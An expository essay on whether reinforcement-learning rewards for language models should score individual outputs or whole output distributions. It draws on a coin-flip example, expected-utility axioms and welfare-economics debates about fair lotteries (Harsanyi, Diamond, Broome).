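# Should AI rewards score individual outputs or the distribution a policy produces?

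## What does it mean to score an output, and to score a policy?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The procedure usually scores each answer on its own. This makes sense for most requests. A correct proof, for example, is good whatever else the model might have written. But when the request is to flip a coin, "heads" and "tails" are both acceptable answers, and a model that always answers "heads" still isn't flipping a coin. The fault is in how often the model gives each answer, so it can't be seen in any single answer.

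Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, contrast a random draw with a mathematics problem, which has a right answer to check the model's against. Any outcome with a positive target probability is a valid draw, so only the frequencies can be wrong. Wrong frequencies rarely matter when a chatbot flips a coin, but they can matter when researchers use a model to simulate survey respondents, or when an office asks one to choose between two equally deserving applicants for the last place on a course.

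An *output* is one complete response. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability for every possible output. A language model is a policy. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn, so a model that opens with "It's" with probability 0.8 and then continues with "heads" with probability 0.5 produces "It's heads" with probability 0.4. The software can also skip the draw and take the most likely token every time. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this method, which is called greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a model that puts 51% on "heads" always answers "heads".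 The policy a user faces therefore includes the sampling rule.

Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a *lottery*. For a given prompt, a policy is a lottery over outputs. In the coin example, the probability p of "heads" describes that lottery completely.

A *sample-level reward* is a number that depends on the prompt and one output, and not on how likely the policy was to produce that output. A rule that gives a higher reward for "tails" whenever the model has been producing too many heads is not a sample-level reward, because the number it assigns to an output changes as the policy changes. *Poly-EPO* (2026), which trains models on scores for whole sets of outputs, notes that a set's score can be rewritten as a reward for each member, but that this reward depends on the policy and so is no longer a fixed external standard. A *distribution-level objective*, such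 as "heads half the time", ranks whole probability distributions over outputs, and its score for a distribution need not equal the average score of the outputs.

### From human comparisons to a reward

The best-known source of sample-level rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF's standard three-stage form to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a base model, which can only continue a text, on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

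The judgements are comparisons. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. In their running example, taken from a public dataset of such choices, two models answer the question of who the president of South Africa is. One named Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred this second answer. The practice continues. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives to crowd workers.

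To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two outputs y₁ and y₂, it sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

where r is the unknown reward. Dividing through by the numerator shows that only the difference between the two rewards matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Fitting means finding the function r under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice r is itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Adding 10 to the reward of every output for a prompt changes no prediction, so the data cannot fix the absolute level.

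In the coin example, annotators who compare "heads" with "tails" have no reason to favour either, so their choices split about evenly and the fitted rewards come out about equal. These rewards accurately record what people think of the two outputs, but they contain no information about how often each should appear, because the annotators never saw any frequencies.

Some sample-level rewards don't use human judges. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as the main area of new work, a program checks the answer and typically gives 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

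### The average score of a policy

Given a reward, the last stage of training looks for a policy π with a high expected reward. For one prompt, leaving x out of the notation, this is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and each reward is weighted by its output's probability. Training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

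In the first column of scores below for the coin example, both answers earn a reward of 1. In the second, "heads" still earns 1, but "tails" earns only 0.9 because of an irregularity in the fitted reward model.

| Policy | J when both answers earn 1 | J when "heads" earns 1 and "tails" 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "tails" (p = 0) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Fair coin (p = 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| "Heads" nine times in ten (p = 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
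| Always "heads" (p = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal rewards, every policy scores the same, so training on expected reward doesn't favor the fair coin over the stuck one. With unequal rewards, J equals 0.9 + 0.1p, which rises with p and is highest at p = 1. The fair coin always scores halfway between the two policies that never vary. Even a difference in reward too small for any annotator to defend makes a policy that always answers "heads" the best available. Consistent with this, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that training for expected reward can in practice produce policies with much of their probability on single outputs.

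An average can also hide how rewards are spread. Suppose one policy always produces an output worth 0.5, while another produces an output worth 1 half the time and a worthless one the other half. Both have J = 0.5. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from cases like this, where policies with the same mean reward differ greatly in their chance of a very good result, and proposes objectives that use the whole distribution of rewards rather than only the mean. Such objectives still could not distinguish a fair coin from a biased one. If "heads" and "tails" both earn 1, then every policy earns 1 with certainty, and all policies have the same distribution of rewards. The fair coin differs in how often each output occurs, and that information is lost when both outputs are replaced by the same number.

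### Why average at all? The expected-utility axioms

A serious argument for averaging comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions can be described as maximising the average of some score, called a utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) both set out the conditions.

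*Completeness* requires that, of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good. *Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Continuity* requires that if B lies between A and C in value, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The encyclopedia gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

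Disputes about fair lotteries are mostly about the fourth condition, the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same weighting. The apple coin gives an apple on heads, the banana coin gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Independence requires this person to choose the apple coin, whatever the weighting. Suppose the utilities are 6 for the apple, 4 for the banana and 10 for the chocolate, and each coin lands heads 30% of the time. The apple coin is then worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8, and the banana coin is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2. Chocolate adds 7 to both values, so it cannot affect their order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*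 (2025) compares the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra.

Preferences have a utility function whose average reproduces them if and only if they satisfy all four conditions. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this result to machine learning. It states that a score on single trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent observes and does, can express preferences over lotteries of trajectories if and only if those preferences satisfy the same four conditions. When a model answers one prompt, the trajectory is just the prompt and the output. So the average of a sample-level reward can rank every possible policy correctly only if the designer's goal satisfies independence.

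Maximising the average reward in RLHF assumes that the reward works as a utility. Averaging the traveller's utility of 3/4 makes sense because it came from a choice involving a lottery. A Bradley–Terry reward, however, comes from choices between two outputs that the annotator could read in full, with no chance involved. A reward difference of 1 means that about 73% of choices went one way. This may be because one output is slightly better and people sometimes misjudge, or because people firmly disagree. In either case, a designer can't tell from the reward difference what gamble between a better and a worse output would be as good as a middling one.

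Not everyone accepts independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of a counterexample by the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 on every ticket, or $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, a person can have $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. The two choices differ only in what 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options, so switching violates independence. No utility function u fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires the reverse. Yet people have a reason to switch, because an empty ticket seems worse when it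 replaces a sure gain. They care about how the possible outcomes relate to one another, which a score that values each outcome separately can't capture.

### Before the draw and after it

A lottery can be judged *ex ante*, by people's chances before the draw, or *ex post*, by what they hold afterwards. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) gives the example of two people who want one indivisible item. A lottery that gives each an equal chance is fair ex ante, and the equal chances excuse the unequal result because one person must end up with nothing. Now suppose there are two items of equal value and a coin toss decides who gets both. The chances are still equal, but they don't excuse the result, which is unfair ex post because each person could have received one item.

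Formal work on fair division makes the same distinction. In *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), ex ante fairness compares expected utilities, whereas ex post fairness covers every allocation that could occur. A random allocation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives two examples using envy-freeness, which means that nobody would rather have another person's share. One allocation is envy-free in expectation but has only a 0.0099 probability of being envy-free after the draw. The other is not envy-free in expectation but has a 0.99 probability of being envy-free after the draw.

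The conflict does not show up in total welfare because, as the same paper observes, expected total welfare is the same whether one adds up people's expectations beforehand or averages the totals afterwards. Suppose the single item is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The total is then 1 whether a coin toss decides who gets the item or it simply goes to the first person. A reward that counts total benefit gives both policies the same score, even though the second person has no chance of getting the item without the toss. Any sample-level reward is ex post in this sense, because it scores one realised output and the chances enter only later, as weights.

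### Three meanings of "distributional"

Researchers use "distributional" to mean several different things, and conflating them causes much confusion. One meaning is the spread of outputs for a single prompt, as in the coin example.

Another is the pattern of treatment across prompts and people. A model might write reference letters for a thousand applicants, each defensible by itself, and still write less warmly for one group than for another. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020) notes that an allocation of goods that keeps envy small can still seem unfair if it systematically favours some people. Averages over users hide this pattern, just as averages over outputs hide the stuck coin. *RLHF* (Sharma, Mehta and Raina, 2025) cites a test of cultural norms on which one model scored 64% overall but 39% for the culture it served worst.

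The spread of a policy's answers to one prompt is distinct from how the policy treats different groups. A policy that gives the same answer to a prompt every time has no spread, but it may still treat groups very differently. The two are connected when many people send the same prompt, because each user's chance of getting an answer becomes roughly the proportion of users who get it. If a thousand users each ask for a coin flip, a policy that says "heads" with probability 0.5 will give "heads" to about 500 of them.

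The remaining use concerns the reward model's uncertainty about its own score. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace an output's single reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards, to stop policies from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also predicts a distribution for each output, and compares it with the spread of ratings from different people. Both ideas are useful, but they address a different problem, because the distribution describes doubt or disagreement about one output. Hahami and colleagues then reduce the distribution to a single number. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, their cautious version of the reward is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, where β is the weight on the penalty for leaving the reference policy. With a mean of 2, a variance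 of 0.4 and β = 0.2, the output receives a reward of 1.

Whether a reward should score a distribution is therefore a question about the spread of outputs and the pattern of treatment, and better knowledge of the reward does not settle it. Even if we knew for certain that "heads" and "tails" each deserve a 1, a policy that always answers "heads" would still get the full reward.

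## When can a lottery be better than every outcome it may produce?

An average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it. So anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility must hold that a lottery is at most as good as the best outcome it may produce. This seems right for one person choosing between holidays, but less so when two equally deserving applicants want the last place on a course. Many people think that tossing a coin is then better than giving the place to either applicant outright, even though the toss can only end with one of them having it.

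Economists have argued since the 1960s over whether a lottery can be better than every outcome it may produce, largely because a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to rule it out.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi asked how society should rank lotteries, given how its members rank them. "Society" here means whoever judges on everyone's behalf, such as a government or an official. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, gives a modern statement of the theorem. Take any set of outcomes, and all the lotteries that have finitely many of them as prizes. There are three conditions:

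- Each individual i ranks these lotteries by the expected value of some utility function uᵢ.
- Society also ranks them by the expected value of some utility function, v.
- If every individual finds two lotteries equally good, society finds them equally good too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Given the first two conditions, Pareto indifference holds if and only if there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every outcome x,

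v(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

Social utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities. These conditions alone allow negative weights, so a society could count one member's gains as losses. *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) excludes this by adding strict Pareto, under which society prefers a lottery that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. One can then choose weights that are all positive.

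*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses almost no mathematics to prove that social utility is the sum of individual utilities, rather than their product or the utility of the worst-off person. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. Social utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. We want to find x, the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

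Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, so she is indifferent between the tosses, and Bob is indifferent for the same reason. By Pareto indifference, society must be indifferent too. Because society ranks by expected utility,

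½x + ½ × 0 = ½ v(apple, coconut) + ½ v(coconut, strawberry)

and so x is the sum of the two social utilities on the right. Each of these depends on one person. While Bob gets a coconut regardless, only Ann's view counts, and to Ann an apple is exactly as good as a chance a of a banana and otherwise a coconut. So v(apple, coconut) is a × w, where w is the social utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. By the same reasoning v(coconut, strawberry) is s × z, where z is the social utility of the reverse. Hence x = wa + zs. If a is 0.6, s is 0.5 and both weights are one half, x is 0.55.

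The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi's own proof makes the same unstated assumption, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, but the theorem holds without it. The proof's first step matters more for the coin toss, because it treats a toss in which two people both win or both lose as exactly as good as a toss in which one wins and the other loses.

Harsanyi also derived the same sum in another way. He imagined an impartial observer who ranks policies given an equal chance of being anyone in society and having that person's tastes. If the observer obeys the expected-utility axioms and adopts each person's preferences when imagining being that person, the value of a policy is the average of everyone's utility.

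Amartya Sen objected that none of this establishes utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the largest total of well-being, because the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with nothing have about 3.2, although their total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen. But his objection doesn't show that a coin toss can be better than both of its possible outcomes. However one converts well-being into utility, an outcome in which Ann has the place and Bob doesn't has a fixed value, and a lottery over such outcomes is worth the average of their values.

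### Diamond's coin

In a two-page comment in 1967, the economist Peter Diamond considered one indivisible good and two people, each of whom has utility 1 with the good and 0 without it. Society can give the good to person 1, which yields the utilities (1, 0), or toss a fair coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Diamond held that the coin toss is better because it gives person 2 "a fair shake".

Independence forbids this preference, in four steps:

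1. The two people have equal claims, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good.
2. Mix each of these, half and half, with (1, 0). By independence, the two mixtures are also equally good.
3. Mixing (1, 0) with itself just gives (1, 0). Mixing (0, 1) with (1, 0) gives the fair coin.
4. So the fair coin is exactly as good as (1, 0).

Anyone who strictly prefers the coin accepts step 1 but rejects step 4. Step 3 is arithmetic, so they must reject independence. Giving up the equality in step 1 would not make their preference consistent with independence, because if (1, 0) were better than (0, 1), independence would rank the coin strictly between them.

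Some reasons for drawing lots don't conflict with independence. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge thought the crew should have drawn lots to decide who went, partly because a lottery guards against partiality. A utilitarian can agree, since a prejudiced crew may well choose worse. Diamond's example involves no prejudice, and its two possible results are equally good, so flipping a coin must be better for some other reason.

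### Three options with the same expected total

A third option shows that wanting equality is not enough to settle the matter. In this option, a coin toss decides whether both people get the good or neither does, giving utilities of (1, 1) or (0, 0). We will call this the shared coin, Diamond's the split coin, and (1, 0) for certain the gift.

*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) distinguishes three competing approaches to such cases. A utilitarian looks only at expected total utility. An ex ante egalitarian works out each person's expected utility and then looks at how equal these are. An ex post egalitarian assesses how equal each possible outcome is and then averages those assessments.

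We can put numbers on the two egalitarian views using the equally-distributed equivalent, as Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) call it in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*. This is the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as a given distribution. A simple version averages the square roots of the two utilities and squares the result. For (1, 0) this gives (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)² = 0.25. When the distribution is already equal, the equivalent is the utility everyone has, so (½, ½) scores 0.5.

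| Option | Expected utilities | Expected total | Ex ante egalitarian score | Ex post egalitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift: (1, 0) for certain | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Split coin: (1, 0) or (0, 1) | ½ and ½ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shared coin: (1, 1) or (0, 0) | ½ and ½ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The utilitarian is indifferent between all three options. The ex ante egalitarian ranks both coins above the gift but is indifferent between them, because they give each person the same chances. The ex post egalitarian prefers the shared coin, which never leaves one person ahead of the other, and is indifferent between the split coin and the gift.

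Each egalitarian therefore rejects a different Harsanyi condition. Preferring the split coin to the gift violates expected utility at the level of society, as the four steps above show. Preferring the shared coin to the split coin violates Pareto indifference, since each person is indifferent between the two. An egalitarian with this second preference rejects the first step of the proof about Ann and Bob.

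A concern for ex post equality can require overriding a preference that everyone shares. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one coin toss gives two people utilities of 9 and 81 or the reverse, and another gives them 25 and 64 or the reverse. Both people prefer the first toss, because each has an expected utility of 45 from it and 44.5 from the second. But an observer who adds up the square roots of the utilities chooses the second, because its total is 5 + 8 = 13 however the coin lands, while the total for the first is 3 + 9 = 12. Diamond's preference doesn't have this consequence, which is a reason to think that a concern for fair chances is easier to defend than a concern for equal results.

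### Must society be as rational as its members?

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists have no special exemption from "Bayesian rationality", by which he meant the expected-utility axioms. *Fairness and utilitarianism without independence* (Ma and Safra, 2017) summarises his demand as a requirement that society be at least as rational as its members, so if independence binds individuals, it binds society. The demand has some force, because an official who decides who gets a kidney ought to meet higher standards of consistency than someone choosing lunch.

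Sen replied, in papers of 1976 and 1977, that this begged the question. He argued that Harsanyi couldn't assume independence was part of rationality, because Diamond's example was a reason to doubt it. Sen didn't dispute that society should be rational. Ma and Safra agree with him, and add that principles for social decisions should come from social norms, not from the behaviour of individuals.

There is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. If I'm indifferent between an apple and a pear, nobody has grounds to complain when I take the apple. But society may be indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1) because two people have equally strong, opposing claims. Person 2 can then object if we simply choose (1, 0), and tossing a coin answers that objection.

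Still, Diamond's preference violates more than independence. Suppose the gift improves slightly, from (1, 0) to (1.01, 0). Society now ranks it above both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If society's preference for the coin was more than marginal, it will still choose to toss, and however the coin lands, it will rank the result below the gift it turned down. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is better however things turn out. Mongin and Pivato point out that many theories that give up expected utility keep this principle. Sen was right that Harsanyi had not proved his point, but a defender of the coin must either explain why dominance fails here or redescribe the outcomes so that having had a fair chance is part of what person 2 receives.

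### Quadratic welfare

Epstein and Segal showed that a theory can drop independence and still be precise. They keep expected utility for individuals, strict Pareto, and the requirement that society's ranking be complete, transitive and continuous. They replace independence with two other axioms.

*Mixture symmetry* is weaker than independence. It requires that if lotteries p and q are equally good, a mixture with weight α on p and 1 − α on q is as good as the mixture with the weights swapped. For Diamond's good, a lottery that favours person 1 by two to one must be as good as one that favours person 2 by two to one. *Randomisation preference* applies only when people's interests conflict. If p and q are equally good for society, but someone strictly prefers p and someone else strictly prefers q, then the half-and-half mixture must be strictly better than either. This axiom is incompatible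 with expected utility at the level of society.

They proved that a society satisfies all these axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by a function W of people's expected utilities with three properties. W is quadratic, meaning that it is a sum of multiples of the utilities, their squares and their pairwise products. It rises whenever someone's expected utility rises. It is also strictly quasi-concave, so if two different sets of expected utilities are equally good, the set halfway between them is better.

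A simple function of this kind for two people is

W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂

The function W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂ equals (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂) − 1, which has the required shape as long as utilities aren't negative. Giving the good to one person for certain scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and flipping a fair coin for it scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. If person 1 gets the good with probability p, then W = 1 + p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½ and has the same value at p = ⅓ and p = ⅔, as mixture symmetry requires.

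The coin scores higher than either result only because the u's are expected utilities. If we applied W to each result and averaged, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both score 1, and so would the coin. The bonus comes from the term p(1 − p), which multiplies one person's chance by the other's, and no value attached to a single result can reproduce it.

When claims are unequal, whether a lottery is best can depend on the function's coefficients. Suppose the place on the course is worth 3 to person 1 and 1 to person 2. Then W = 1 + 5p − 3p², which is highest at p = 5/6, so the best choice is a lottery that gives person 1 a 5/6 chance. Under another function from Epstein and Segal's class, ½u₁² + ½u₂² + 2u₁u₂, a coin flip between equal claimants still scores higher than giving either of them the place outright, by 0.75 to 0.5, but the best choice in this unequal case is to give person 1 the place outright.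 The axioms therefore constrain how a society can consistently value chances, but they don't determine how much a fair chance is worth compared with a better use of the good.

### Life chances and accidents of birth

Harsanyi also replied to Diamond that, even if chances matter, birth was already a lottery. Each of us might have been born as anyone, so an official who tosses a coin adds nothing. Epstein and Segal consider a version in which society must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour, one green and the other blue. If the rule is to draft the green-eyed person, both arguably had an equal chance before birth. Epstein and Segal reply that whether that is enough depends on whether society still regards the two claims as equal once eye colours are settled. If it does, it should toss the coin. They answer the worry that society would have to keep tossing for ever in the same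 way, by letting its judgement depend on the chances people have already had.

Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) build a theory on this disagreement in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*. Their impartial observer faces one lottery over which person to be and another over what happens. Under the gift, the observer has a one-half chance of being person 1, who gets the good. Under the split coin, the observer's chance of having the good is also one half, but each person has a chance of getting it. Harsanyi's observer cares only about the overall chance of one half.

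Grant and colleagues keep independence for each lottery's own bearer. Individuals obey it over what happens to them, and the observer obeys it over who they might be. When imagining being a particular person, the observer adopts that person's preferences. The authors also assume that whenever someone strictly prefers one lottery over outcomes to another, somebody else strictly prefers the reverse. Under that assumption, these requirements hold if and only if the observer ranks policies by

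V = Σ zᵢ φᵢ(Uᵢ)

where zᵢ is the probability of being person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is an increasing function. Economists call this *generalised utilitarianism*. With equal chances of being either person and φ the square root, the gift scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and the split coin scores √½, or about 0.71.

The shape of φ depends on how the observer views Harsanyi's natural lottery. The functions are all concave, meaning each further unit of expected utility adds less, if and only if the observer weakly prefers real chances in life to accidents of birth. An observer who treats the two as interchangeable must be a utilitarian. The theory also lets φ differ between people, so an observer can prefer that a risk fall on someone who is comfortable with risk.

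In place of independence, Ma and Safra assume only that mixing two equally good policies never makes things worse when people disagree about them. They also assume that accidents of birth are as good as real chances. Together with impartiality and respect for each person's preferences, these assumptions again yield utilitarianism, which is indifferent to the coin. So within the impartial-observer framework, someone who strictly prefers the coin has to hold that a chance one might have had before birth is no substitute for a chance one actually gets. That seems to me to describe what person 2 is asking for, but it is a moral claim that the mathematics can't establish.

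### Can one rule respect both kinds of fairness?

Quadratic welfare and generalised utilitarianism both rank the split coin above the gift, but they rank the split coin and the shared coin equally, because both depend only on expected utilities. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, prove that this shared limitation is not a coincidence. They consider one person's preferences over pairs of payments, one to "me" and one to "you", and over fair coin tosses between such pairs.

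Their version of independence is weak because it covers only the half-and-half mixtures that these coin tosses make. Their condition of ex ante fairness for you is also weak, since a single case is enough to meet it. For example, I might find 8 for me and 5 for you at least as good as 7 each, but strictly prefer 7 each if the other side of the coin gives me 1,000 and you nothing. I make this sacrifice because you do badly on the other side. Independence rules out every such case, so no preferences satisfy both conditions. Independence is also incompatible with the mirror-image condition, fairness for me, in which I take more for myself because the other side of the coin favours you.

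Their remaining theorem concerns ex post fairness, which requires that in at least one case I prefer a toss in which we do well or badly together to one in which our fortunes are opposed. No transitive preferences can combine this with two further conditions:

- My preferences between risks to myself, with your results held fixed, don't depend on what those results are.
- Swapping what happens on heads with what happens on tails makes no difference.

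For the proof, suppose I prefer the shared coin to the split coin. If you receive 1 on heads and 0 on tails, I would rather receive my 1 on heads, when you receive yours, than on tails. Now reverse your results, so that you receive 0 on heads and 1 on tails. By the first condition, I must still prefer to receive my 1 on heads, but this now gives us opposite results. By the second condition, heads and tails are interchangeable, so I prefer the split coin to the shared coin, which contradicts the assumption.

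Any rule that depends only on people's expected utilities, and increases with my own, meets the first of these conditions. This is why neither quadratic welfare nor generalised utilitarianism can favour the shared coin. A rule that respects both kinds of fairness must let the value of my risks depend on what happens to you in the same event.

Fudenberg and Levine give a simple way to take account of both chances and results. They score the expected results, score each actual result and average those scores, then take a weighted average of the two. Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler, in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, likewise hold that taking account of both requires dealing with inequality and uncertainty together. With equal weights on the two egalitarian scores in the table above, the gift gets 0.25, the split coin 0.375 and the shared coin 0.5. Unlike either score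 alone, this rule gives all three options different scores, but it violates both independence and Pareto indifference.

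## What can be said against preferring the coin toss?

Diamond's preference conflicts with independence only if "Ann gets the last place on the course after a fair toss" is the same outcome as "Ann gets it because an official picked her". A common reply is that these are different outcomes, in which case someone who prefers the coin can still accept expected utility theory. Others accept the conflict and argue against preferring the coin. Once the toss has favoured Ann, the official faces the same choice between giving her the place and tossing again, so the same preference seems to call for another toss, and then another.

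### Is a fair win a different outcome?

Suppose "Ann gets the place by decree" has a social utility of 1 and "Ann gets the place after a fair draw" has 1.25, with the same two values for Bob. Giving either of them the place by decree is then worth 1, and the coin toss is worth ½ × 1.25 + ½ × 1.25 = 1.25, so society prefers the coin toss and still maximises expected utility. The argument against Diamond treats the coin toss as a mixture of "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it". Under the finer description, that mixture has two decrees as its prizes, whereas the coin toss has two fair wins, so they are different lotteries. This also removes the problem with dominance, because an official who turns down a slightly better decree, worth 1.01, ends up with 1.25 however the coin lands.

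The philosopher John Broome proposes adding a measure of ex ante fairness to each individual's utility, as Fleurbaey (2006) describes in *Assessing risky social decisions*. If being passed over without a draw lowers Bob's utility by 0.25, the gift yields utilities of 1 and −0.25, a total of 0.75. Either result of the coin toss yields a total of 1, so Harsanyi's sum favours the coin. It matters that the loss is in Bob's own utility, because if society valued fair draws but nobody's utility reflected them, Pareto indifference would fail.

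A more general construction treats a social state as a pair (x, q), where x is who gets the good and q is the procedure that decided it. Each person has a utility for every such pair, and society adds these up. If Ann and Bob each get 0.1 extra utility from an even draw, whoever wins it, the coin toss scores 1.2 and giving Ann the good outright scores 1. The sum reflects whatever idea of procedural fairness the members hold, which can be awkward. If neither cares how officials decide, the coin toss loses its advantage, even though an official who simply picks Ann treats Bob exactly as before.

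### How much is half a chance worth?

Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that a fair draw may add value because a chance of a good is itself worth something, and its marginal value diminishes. A 50% chance of the good is then worth more than half as much as the good itself. Let g(p) be the value to a person of a chance p of the good, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The gift has a total value of 1, and the coin toss has a total value of 2g(½), which is about 1.41 if g(p) = √p.

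The case for the coin toss depends on the shape of g. Some people dislike risk, and for them a half chance of the good may be worth less than half as much as the good itself. If g(p) = p², the coin scores only 0.5, so an official who adds up these values should avoid tossing. A dislike of inequality can outweigh this if it is strong enough. Suppose society thinks $100 for one person and nothing for the other is as good as $40 each. Then tossing the coin is better than giving one person the $100 outright if both people value an even chance of $100 at $50, but worse if they value it at $30.

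People may also differ in how they value chances. Suppose Ann values a probability p of getting the place at √p, while Bob values it at p. Their total value is highest, at 1.25, when Ann has a 25% chance and Bob has a 75% chance. A fair coin gives about 1.21. Someone who thinks that equal claims deserve equal chances therefore can't rely on maximizing this total to give people those chances, even when the place would benefit both equally.

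### Do the axioms still exclude anything?

Fleurbaey notes that one can save independence by recording the history of each outcome, but that the axiom then "loses its bite". A short argument shows how far this goes. Let V(q) be any numerical score for lotteries, however strange. Describe each outcome as "y, from lottery q", and give it the utility

v(y, q) = V(q)

whatever y is. The expected utility of q is then V(q), because its probabilities sum to 1. So an official who thinks the best coin is one weighted 70 to 30 towards Ann also maximises expected utility. So does the person in Allais's example, who can give a lower utility to "nothing, after passing up a sure $2,400". If any difference in procedure may change the outcome, the axioms exclude no ranking that has a numerical score.

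Broome answered by restricting how outcomes can be described. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it reasonable to prefer one to the other. The fairness of the draw passes this test, because Bob has less to complain about if he loses by a coin toss than if he loses on an official's whim, but the colour of the coin doesn't. Independence then rules out some preferences again, but only after a moral judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement can't come from the axiom. Diamond and Broome would both toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to accommodate the preference by dropping dominance or by refining the outcomes.

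Stefánsson (2015) develops a theory in which the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened. For example, Bob's loss is less bad if he might have won. The theory represents this dependence explicitly, which is more disciplined than attaching a new label to every outcome.

Describing outcomes more finely also creates options that nobody can offer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to every probability distribution over outcomes, including one in which "Ann wins after a fair draw" is certain. But a draw that Ann is certain to win isn't fair. Society would have to rank this impossible option against the others, and the utility of 1.25 gets its meaning partly from such comparisons.

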